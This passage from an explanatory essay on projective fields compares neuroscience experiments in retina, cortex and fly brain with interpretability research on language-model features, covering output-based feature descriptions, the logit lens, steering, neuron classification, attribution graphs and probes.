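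A second drug blocked gap junctions, channels that carry electrical signals directly between cells. In tests with 8 bipolar cells and 444 ganglion cells, it weakened the bipolar cells' effects and removed the most distant ones. The long-range effects thus seem to spread sideways through electrically coupled cells, probably the bipolar cells themselves.

The measured fields probably still miss some inhibition. To suppress a ganglion cell, a single bipolar cell must excite an amacrine cell enough to make it release transmitter, and current in one bipolar cell may often fail to do that. Asari and Meister expected averaging over a ring of electrodes around the bipolar cell to reveal a stronger inhibitory surround.

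### What the receptive fields would have predicted

The retina also offers a test of whether one could skip the measurement and calculate the projective field from receptive fields. If every stage were linear, a ganglion cell's receptive field would be the sum of the receptive fields of the bipolar cells around it, each weighted by that cell's effect on the ganglion cell:

R_G(x) = Σ_y R_B(x − y) P_B(−y)

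Here R_G and R_B are the receptive fields of the ganglion cell and of a bipolar cell, P_B is the bipolar cell's projective field, and the sum runs over the positions *y* of the bipolar cells. For bell-shaped fields, the squares of the diameters add, so the average ganglion cell's receptive field should measure √(0.16² + 0.42²), or 0.45 millimetres. It actually measured 0.24 millimetres. The two measured receptive fields imply a projective field of √(0.24² − 0.16²), or 0.18 millimetres, which is less than half the measured 0.42 millimetres.

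Asari and Meister gave two explanations for the difference between the predicted and measured receptive fields. The missing inhibitory surround would make the predicted field smaller. More importantly, they had measured the projective fields in darkness or steady light, but the receptive fields with a flickering pattern. They found that a bipolar cell's effects differ when the retina is responding to a changing stimulus.

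### The same cell in a different scene

When Asari and Meister flickered the light over the whole retina, the 15 bipolar cells they tested had much weaker effects on ganglion cells. Excitatory effects became several times rarer, and the most distant ones disappeared. This is probably partly because a ganglion cell already receiving many signals has many open channels in its membrane, so one more signal changes its voltage less. Similarly, an extra input changes an artificial unit's output less when the unit is near the flat end of its sigmoid.

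A moving pattern far from the recorded cells, outside a circle one millimetre across around the bipolar cell, had subtler effects. It did not change the baseline activity of the bipolar cell or nearby ganglion cells, but it weakened about a quarter of the bipolar cells' effects on ganglion cells and strengthened about a tenth, in tests with 27 bipolar cells and 1,309 ganglion cells.

The changes depended on the cell types. OFF cells respond to dimming, ON cells to brightening, and ON/OFF cells to both. Both ON and OFF bipolar cells can be fast or slow. The distant motion strengthened the effects of slow OFF bipolar cells on ON/OFF ganglion cells but weakened their effects on OFF ganglion cells. It mostly weakened the effects of fast OFF bipolar cells, regardless of the target cell's type.

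This closely resembles the example of the two invented units with identical responses and different outgoing weights, except that here the same bipolar cell corresponds to each unit at different times. Someone recording only from the bipolar cell would see no change when the distant pattern began to move, although the cell's influence on the retina's output had changed.

Geffen, de Vries and Meister (2007) had already reported such switching in *Retinal ganglion cells can rapidly change polarity from Off to On*. When the image far from a ganglion cell's receptive field suddenly shifts, as it does during a rapid eye movement, many salamander ganglion cells switch from responding to dimming to responding to brightening for about a tenth of a second. These cells receive both OFF and ON signals, and the OFF signals normally dominate. The shift suppresses the OFF pathway and strengthens the ON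 pathway. Depolarising a single amacrine cell of a certain wide-reaching type had the same effect on nearby ganglion cells as the shift. The amacrine cell's function thus includes temporarily changing what other cells respond to. A fixed list of outgoing weights cannot easily describe this function, because the target cells' labels as OFF or ON cells also change.

### Which cells affect which

Asari and Meister sorted the bipolar cells and the ganglion cells into four types each by their responses to light. Of the 16 possible pairings, 15 showed significant effects, and there was too little data to test the last one properly. This wide spread was unexpected given the anatomy, because many bipolar cells send their axons only to particular layers of the inner retina, and many ganglion cells branch only in particular layers.

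OFF bipolar cells affected more ganglion cells than ON bipolar cells did, more strongly and over longer distances, and the fast OFF type had the strongest effects. Effects were more likely to be excitatory when the bipolar and ganglion cells shared a preference for dimming or brightening, and more likely to be inhibitory when their preferences were opposite. Inhibitory effects came more often from fast bipolar cells than from slow ones, which may help inhibition arrive on time even though it has to pass through an extra cell.

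Some retinal ganglion cells respond when an object moves differently from its background. These cells received their signals mainly from fast OFF bipolar cells, as an earlier computational model had predicted. So these bipolar cells probably help the retina detect moving objects, a role their round receptive fields would not have suggested.

The all-to-all pattern should be interpreted with some caution. Asari and Meister defined the cell types by their responses alone, and in the salamander those responses vary continuously instead of falling into clear groups. A finer classification might reveal more selective effects. The salamander's inner retina is also less strictly layered than a mammal's, so signals may mix more.

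In earlier work on the same animal, Asari and Meister (2012) found that one bipolar cell sends very different signals to different ganglion cells. The signals differed in their time course, how they adapted, and how they responded to increases and decreases in the bipolar cell's activity. In the shading network, a hidden unit sends the same number to every output unit, and only the weights differ. Each entry in a bipolar cell's projective field would instead have to be a rule for converting the cell's activity into the signal a ganglion cell receives.

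### From the retina to the cortex

Sejnowski returned to the question in *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience* (2006), a book he edited with the physicist Leo van Hemmen. They invited 23 experts to formulate one unsolved problem each, modeled on David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 mathematical problems. Sejnowski's own problem was "What Are the Projective Fields of Cortical Neurons?"

Projective fields are harder to measure in the cortex than in the retina, because the cortex has no single sheet of output cells and a neuron in the primary visual cortex may have targets in several distant areas. One way to simplify the problem is to trace where a cell's axon goes before studying what its signals do there.

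In *Target dependence of orientation and direction selectivity of corticocortical projection neurons*, Matsui and Ohki (2013) used a virus to make neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice produce a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. About three weeks later, they used a microscope to image the ends of these neurons' axons in two other visual areas, AL and LM, while the anaesthetised mice viewed drifting stripes. This let them measure a cell's tuning at a place its signals reached, without finding its cell body.

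The orientation selectivity score was 1 − *R*⊥/*R*, where *R* is the response to the preferred orientation and *R*⊥ the response to the perpendicular one. It averaged 0.851 for 1,250 responsive axon terminals in AL and 0.829 for 1,630 in LM, so perpendicular stripes produced on average 15 per cent of the preferred response in AL and 17 per cent in LM. Movement opposite to the preferred direction produced on average 54 per cent of the preferred response in AL and 58 per cent in LM. The axons in AL also preferred coarser patterns than the axons in LM did.

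These differences match the known differences between neurons in AL and LM, so the primary visual cortex seems to send each area different information. But the differences are small, and terminals on the same axon respond almost identically, so there were fewer independent measurements than terminals. The difference in orientation selectivity appeared in every animal, but the difference in direction selectivity was not statistically significant when Matsui and Ohki compared averages across animals.

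We can estimate from the published significance level how well orientation selectivity predicts whether an axon terminal is in AL or LM. If the two areas had equal numbers of terminals, guesses based on selectivity alone would be right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Cells with similar tuning evidently send signals to both areas. This is compatible with what happens in the shading network, where units with similar receptive fields contributed to different outputs. It does not show that the cortex works the same way, because Matsui and Ohki did not measure the signals' effects in either area. The images also cannot show whether an axon that ends in AL has another branch in LM.

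### Driving one cortical cell at a time

Measuring a cell's effects on its neighbours in the cortex became practical when experimenters could use light both to activate the cell and to record from those around it. In 2019, Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey did this in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex of awake mice. They triggered spikes in one excitatory neuron at a time while the mice viewed patterns, and measured how the activity of neighbouring neurons changed.

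On average, the neighbours became less active. An excitatory neuron cannot directly suppress another cell, so most of this influence must have passed through inhibitory cells. Someone looking only at the neuron's own synapses would have expected it to excite its neighbours. The influence also varied with distance in a centre-surround pattern, like the effects of the salamander's amacrine cell.

Chettih and Harvey found that neurons suppressed similarly tuned neighbours more than differently tuned ones. They interpreted this as competition between cells that carry similar information, which would reduce repetition in the population's signals. A cell that prefers vertical lines thus tends to suppress neighbours that also prefer them, an effect an experimenter could not have learned from the cell's tuning.

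The experiment measured only the nearby part of a cortical neuron's projective field. The neuron's effects in other areas, which mostly determine whether it helps estimate curvature or find boundaries, were outside the field of view.

### Predicting effects from wiring diagrams

Electron microscopy can show individual synapses, so in principle it can reveal all of a neuron's direct outputs without activating the neuron. In *Spatial readout of visual looming in the central brain of Drosophila*, Morimoto, Nern and colleagues (2020) combined this method with activity measurements to trace the outputs of one type of visual neuron in the fruit fly.

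Fly neurons called LC6 respond to looming, the rapid expansion of an image as an object approaches. Artificially activating them makes a fly take off as if to escape. Each LC6 cell receives signals from a different part of the visual field, but the cells' axons all end in one small, dense bundle, where their branches overlap. Under a light microscope, no map of visual space is visible in the bundle. Researchers had therefore suggested that cells like LC6 signal what is present but not where it is.

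Morimoto and colleagues first searched for neurons with branches in the bundle and found five candidate types. Overlapping branches do not prove a connection, so they activated the LC6 cells with light and recorded from each candidate. All five types responded, while a control type from a neighbouring bundle did not. The brightness of the activity signal rose about ninefold above its resting level in one type, but only about 40 per cent above it in the others.

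These numbers are not direct measures of connection strength because, as the researchers pointed out, they also depend on the target cells' own properties, indirect routes and perhaps how much of the glowing protein each type produced. The strongest responder also fills the bundle more densely, although this probably does not explain the whole difference. Because the light activated the LC6 cells together, the test gives the projective field of a group, not of one cell.

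Morimoto and colleagues next showed flies small looming discs at 98 positions. Two of the target types responded more strongly to some parts of the visual field than to others, so they were still receiving information about position. To find out how, the team traced the LC6 cells' synapses onto these two types in electron microscope images. They estimated each LC6 cell's receptive field from the position of its input branches, then used the connections to estimate the target cells' receptive fields, which agreed with the recordings. Target cells received more synapses from some LC6 cells than from others, and this bias preserved information about position despite the tangled branches.

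Here the wiring diagram correctly predicted where a target cell would respond, but it could not show whether the target cells excite or inhibit the cells they connect to. To infer this, the researchers identified the chemical each type of target cell releases. Two of the five types release acetylcholine, so they probably excite their targets. The other three probably inhibit theirs, but this is less certain for the two that release glutamate, which can excite or inhibit in the fly, depending on the receiving cell.

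Some cells are difficult to describe even with a complete list of synapses. Friedrichsen, Hsiang and colleagues (2024), in *Subcellular pathways through VGluT3-expressing mouse amacrine cells*, studied a mouse amacrine cell that receives and sends signals along the same branches. They had to combine the wiring with recordings from different parts of the cell, because a signal arriving on one branch may mainly affect nearby outputs. Since different parts of the cell can respond to different things and affect different targets, its effects can't be calculated by multiplying a single activity by a list of outgoing weights. Each part may need its own receptive field and projective field.

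## Incoming and outgoing descriptions of units in modern networks

Although researchers can look up every weight in an artificial network, they have mostly described its units by what activates them. Barrett, Morcos and Macke explain in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) that receptive-field analysis became a standard method for artificial networks as well as for the brain. In image-recognition networks, it finds edge-like receptive fields in the early layers and units that respond to whole object categories in the last layer.

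The usual method for language models is similar. Researchers collect the passages of text that activate a unit most strongly, then have another language model describe what the passages have in common. Treating that description as the unit's function relies on the inference rule that Churchland and Sejnowski called untenable. To test how much this method misses, several groups have recently also described each unit by its effect on the model's output.

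### Units and features in a language model

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, to get the scores.

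A neuron in one of these layers has incoming weights, which determine how strongly the current residual stream activates it, and outgoing weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream. The layer multiplies the outgoing weights by the neuron's activity and adds the result to the stream.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. They find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that represents a layer's activity as the sum of a few patterns chosen from many thousands. Olshausen and Field's model represented patches of photographs in much the same way. Each autoencoder feature has incoming weights that determine when it is active and outgoing weights that make up its pattern, so researchers can describe it using either set of weights.

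### From outgoing weights to words

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, turned a feature's outgoing weights into words with a single multiplication:

scores = W_U · norm(v)

Here v is the list of outgoing weights, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest.

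This invented example uses a residual stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of five words. The feature's outgoing weights are (2, −1, −1). Rescaling them would change the size of the scores but not their order, so the table omits rescaling. The last column shows the probabilities if all five words start at 20 per cent and the feature has an activity of 0.5.

| Word | Row of the unembedding matrix | Score | Probability |
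|---|---|---|---|
| war | (2, −1, 0) | 5 | 57% |
| battle | (1, −1, −1) | 4 | 35% |
| trade | (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 5% |
| garden | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 3% |
| peace | (−1, 1, 1) | −4 | 1% |

For instance, the score for "war" is 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) + 0 × (−1) = 5. The feature promotes words about fighting and suppresses "peace" regardless of what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a real feature of this kind that was active mainly in text about business competition. Together, the two descriptions suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

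The list of scores corresponds to the grid of 24 outgoing weights that Sejnowski and Lehky drew for each hidden unit. It is easier to interpret because each output already has a word attached. What the outputs mean is therefore less of a problem than in the cortex, though words can still be ambiguous. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of a small language model that has processed the words "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". Midway through the model, "bug" scored 20.37 higher than "insect". The paper breaks that difference down into features shared by many words, and the largest contributions came from features about software defects.

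### When later layers intervene

Applying the unembedding matrix directly to vectors from the middle of a model is called the logit lens, after "logits", the technical name for the scores. *J-Space* explains that this shows which token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. That assumption is nearly true for a feature close to the end, but a feature in an early layer also affects the output through all the later units that respond to it.

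Suppose a later unit in the invented example has incoming weights of (1, 0, 0), and its activity equals its total input when that is positive. When the feature's activity is 0.5, it adds (1, −0.5, −0.5) to the residual stream, which gives the later unit an activity of 1. If the later unit's outgoing weights are (−1, 0.5, 0.5), it cancels the feature's contribution exactly, so the feature has no effect on the output. If the later unit's outgoing weights are twice as large, the feature ends up promoting "peace" and suppressing "war". The direct reading is the same in all these cases because it uses only the feature's own outgoing weights.

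*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a real example, an early feature in Google's Gemma 2 model that responds to the word "primary". The direct reading of its outgoing weights also gives forms of "primary". But when the feature was strongly amplified, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". The feature had passed the current word to later layers, which used it to predict what usually comes next.

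Some important contributions never appear as words in the output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that a model calculating (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass needs to represent 7 somewhere, although 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found the logit lens useful but often brittle. To correct for the later layers, they trained a separate correction for each layer that converts the residual stream into a form the unembedding matrix can decode. This predicted the model's output more reliably than the logit lens.

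Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used derivatives instead. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change it at the last layer, for the current token and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, and then decoded the activity h with

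softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

This is the multi-layer projective field described earlier, averaged over many inputs. The researchers averaged because they wanted to know what a pattern of activity generally makes the model more likely to output, not how the model uses the pattern in one sentence. However, averaging can cancel out opposite effects in different contexts. The readings were also noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and the basic method covers only concepts that have a single token of their own.

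### How often the two descriptions differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three descriptions of each of about 12,000 features and neurons from four language models. The first was based on the text that activated the feature or neuron most, the second on the vocabulary scores, and the third on the tokens whose scores changed most when it was amplified on 32 random prompts. In each case, a language model summarized the evidence in a short phrase.

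They then gave each phrase an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model used the phrase to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The phrase passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts while amplifying the feature and one set for each of two random features, amplified in the same way. A language model had to pick the set that matched the phrase, so guessing would succeed one time in three.

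Descriptions based on activating text generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test, with some gaps of 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources usually worked best on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their output test as fairly noisy, but the pattern held across models and kinds of feature.

They also compared the descriptions of 100 features by hand. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, did something similar with 215 features and a more elaborate procedure, in which an AI agent repeatedly tested and revised its own descriptions. Both groups included only features whose descriptions had passed tests on both sides. Their categories are not identical, but they correspond roughly:

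| Relation between the two descriptions | Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 41% | 29% |
| Different but connected | 46% | 64% |
| No clear connection | 13% | 7% |

In Liu and colleagues' sample, one feature responded to construction materials and promoted "mortar" and "limestone", so they counted its two descriptions as having the same meaning. Another responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, so its descriptions were different but connected. A third responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", and they found no connection between its descriptions.

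In both samples, the activating text alone would have given an incomplete or misleading account of most features. It would seldom have been useless, though, because a feature's incoming and outgoing descriptions were usually related. As in the shading network, a unit's responses are evidence about its function, but not conclusive evidence. The share of features with related descriptions may be somewhat too high, since a language model helped to sort the pairs and can probably find a link between many pairs of topics.

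An outgoing description can even help researchers find a unit's receptive field. Researchers call a feature dead if it never becomes active on the text they use to test it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from a Gemma 2 model and used their outgoing descriptions to write prompts that might activate them. They succeeded with 62 per cent of the features in the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those in the layers of neurons. They tried about 1,600 prompts on each feature, so some of the successes may be due to the number of attempts, but without the outgoing weights they would have had little to guide their choice of prompts.

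### Choosing features that change the output

The difference between a feature's incoming and outgoing descriptions matters for steering, which means changing a model's output by raising or lowering the activity of chosen features. Someone who wants a model to write about hair might amplify a feature that is active on the word "hair". According to the inference rule, this should work.

Arad and colleagues tested 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They gave each feature an output score by amplifying it once on a neutral prompt and checking whether the tokens in its direct reading became more likely. Its input score was the share of its most activating tokens that appear in the same direct reading.

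High input scores were common in the first half of each model, where output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A late feature whose direct reading was "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

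Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores. On average, the remaining features made the model produce the intended words about twice as often. This result follows partly from the method, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the tokens in the direct reading. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods made by other researchers, is a fairer test because it scores text on whether it contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instructions.

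| Steering method on AxBench | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench's makers reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, as Arad and colleagues repeated it | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, after filtering by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the first row. Compared with their own unfiltered results, filtering improved the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. Filtering also left fewer features to steer with, and asking the model for the concept still worked much better than steering.

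In a later test on a smaller Gemma 2 model, Liu and colleagues accounted for how many features each filter discards. A filter that used their descriptions of both sides did 23 per cent better than no filter and 30.5 per cent better than the output score, so the output score did about 6 per cent worse than no filter. One brief intervention on a neutral prompt is therefore not a dependable measure of a feature's outgoing effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also notes earlier findings that the effects of steering vary with the input and can even be the opposite of what was intended.

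Outgoing weights contain some information about steering before anyone intervenes. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) compared each feature's outgoing weights with those of other features. How closely a feature resembled its neighbours partly predicted how much amplification it needed, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In one of the models tested, this similarity predicted whether a feature could steer the output at all, but not which of the responsive features needed the least amplification.

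### Comparing a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights

In the shading network, a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights were not directly comparable, because the incoming weights connected it to centre-surround units and the outgoing weights to units for curvature. In a transformer, both sets of weights apply to the same residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used this fact to classify neurons in 12 language models without running any text through them.

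Their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

cos = (w_in · w_out) / (|w_in| |w_out|)

If the cosine between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is close to 1, the neuron detects a pattern in the residual stream and adds more of it, which is called enrichment. If the cosine is close to −1, the neuron removes the pattern it detects, which is called depletion. If it is near 0, the neuron adds something in a direction unrelated to the pattern it detects. The later unit in the invented example, with incoming weights of (1, 0, 0) and outgoing weights of (−1, 0.5, 0.5), has a cosine of −0.82 and is a depletion neuron.

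Neurons in recent models have a second set of incoming weights, called the gate. A neuron's activity is the product of the results from the two sets, so it is strongly active only when the gate's pattern is also present. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron "conditional" when its gate responds to a different direction from the one the neuron enriches or depletes.

Conditional enrichment was common in the early and middle layers of all 12 models, while the last few layers tended towards depletion. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, a quarter of neurons had outgoing weights clearly similar or opposite to at least one of their incoming sets. In layers 7 to 11, the share was as high as half.

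One enrichment neuron in another model, OLMo-7B, detects that "review" is a likely next word and makes it even more likely. A conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when words like "nowadays" are likely next words and "these" is absent, probably because of the phrase "these days". Both neurons promote a particular word, but in very different circumstances, so their outgoing weights alone would not be enough to describe them.

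The weights also have a symmetry like the one that allowed hidden units in the shading network to be reversed. Changing the sign of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's effect the same for every input, so a label such as "detects *review*" can depend on an arbitrary choice of sign if it is based on only one of them.

This method covers every neuron and takes very little compute, but for the three quarters of neurons in the Llama model that fall near zero, it shows only that the two directions differ. Directions can also be misleading, since Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose two sets of incoming weights were nearly at right angles but detected the same concept. They chose their examples from the last layers, where neurons are easiest to interpret, and left later ablation experiments to test whether the neurons in each class do what its name suggests.

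### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which connect the outgoing side of one feature to the incoming side of the next. They trained a set of features to stand in for the neurons of the model they were studying. For a given prompt, the graph has a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature and each likely next token. In simplified form, the strength of a connection between two features is

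contribution = a × (v · u)

where *a* is the first feature's activity, v its outgoing weights and u the second feature's incoming weights. In the invented example, the feature with an activity of 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the later unit.

One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features related to capitals then activated another group, which promoted the answer "Austin". The researchers named the Texas features after the idea they represented and the last group after the output it promoted. To check the graph, they replaced the activity for Texas in the original model with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

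*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly traces connections between features. One feature marks plural subject nouns such as "dogs" and affects a feature several layers later that helps select a plural verb. An earlier feature has some effect on nearly everything that follows it, so it is hard to pick out the few connections that matter from the many weak ones.

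The Anthropic researchers set out several limits of their graphs:

- Each graph applies to one prompt, so a feature may have different connections in the next.
- The method holds attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens each position draws on, and a graph cannot explain why it picked those tokens.
- The substitute features reproduce the original neurons imperfectly. The graph includes the remainder as unexplained errors.
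- Inactive features do not appear, even when the reason they were inactive is important.
- The substitute features may reach the right answer by a different route from the original neurons.

They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For those prompts, an attribution graph comes closer than any list of words to what Lehky and Sejnowski asked for, because it shows both what activated each feature and what that feature affected.

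### Information that the network does not use

Researchers often test what a layer represents by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from the layer's activity. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. DeCharms and Zador's neuron without an axon is an extreme case, because it could carry information but not send it to other neurons.

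Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied why a direction in a model's activity can reveal a concept and yet have little influence on the output. They measured how strongly the model expresses a concept by the total probability of the words that go with it. For a small change along the direction, the change in that probability is approximately the product of three factors:

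- Capacity is how much the change affects the scores of any words at all.
- Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are. It is largest when they have a total probability of one half.
- Alignment is how well the changes in the scores favour the concept's words over others. It can be negative.

In the simplest case, the change raises the scores of all the concept's words by a small amount δ and leaves other words' scores unchanged. If *P* is the total probability of the concept's words, the product is then *P*(1 − *P*)δ, which has the same form as the slope of the sigmoid. The product is 0.25δ when *P* is 0.5 but only about 0.01δ when *P* is 0.01, so the same increase in scores has about one twenty-fifth of the effect.

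Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models. Using 16,000 passages of web text, they added a direction for each concept to the model's activity and measured how this changed the likelihood of the concept's words. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent when responsiveness and alignment were high, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent when capacity and alignment were high. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding a concept's direction made its words less likely.

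Capacity was typically concentrated in about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, out of several thousand dimensions. These directions changed with the context, much as a salamander bipolar cell's effects changed with the scene.

The position of the change also mattered. For the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones. But adding the direction for green at the word "green" had an estimated effect on the answer 3.2 times as large as adding it at the last position, because the direction was much better aligned at "green".

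Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only directions with high capacity. Probe accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but steering with the probes improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model. Ordinary probes had therefore relied partly on directions that predicted the concept well but had little effect on what the model did next. This is strong evidence for an updated form of the 1988 warning, because the researchers could observe both the information and its effects. The evidence covers only effects on the next several tokens, so information that looks unused could still matter much later in a long text.

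Ablation experiments give similar reason for caution about highly selective units. Barrett and colleagues describe work on image-recognition networks in which researchers removed units one at a time, as Lehky and Sejnowski did in 1990. A unit's selectivity for one category of image had little relation to how much its removal reduced overall accuracy. A later analysis found a weak relation between selectivity and the worst damage to any single category. Some highly selective units were critical for one category, but many were unimportant.

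*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports on ten features in a language model that respond to people's names. The most selective one responded 321 times as strongly to "Sid" as to its comparison names, but removing it had one of the three smallest effects. Sorting features by selectivity can therefore put minor ones at the top of the list. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, but with only ten features, a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so the result does not show that selectivity makes a feature less important.

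### What happened to the term

Most of this research shares Lehky and Sejnowski's idea without drawing on their work. Arad and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Barrett and colleagues do not cite them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Gerstner and Schütze, and Shafran and Geva trace their questions to earlier studies of language models. Sejnowski asked about the projective fields of cortical neurons in a chapter of *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience*, and Barrett and colleagues cite another chapter of that book, by Olshausen and Field.

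Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, cite the 1988 paper but use its term "projective field" in a different sense. They write about convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at many positions across an image. They define a neuron's projective field as the set of neurons that receive its output, and they explain how to calculate the size of that set.

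If a filter is *f* pixels wide and moves *s* pixels at a time, each pixel affects *f*/*s* positions in each direction, rounded up or down depending on where the pixel is. A filter 5 pixels wide that moves 2 pixels at a time gives 2 or 3 positions in each direction, so a pixel's projective field covers 2 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 2 or 3 × 3 positions. With ten such filters, the projective field contains 40, 60 or 90 neurons.

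This number can help someone design a network in which every pixel has a similar amount of influence, but it leaves out the strengths and signs of the connections. By this definition, all 27 hidden units in the shading network have the same projective field, because each connects to all 24 output units.
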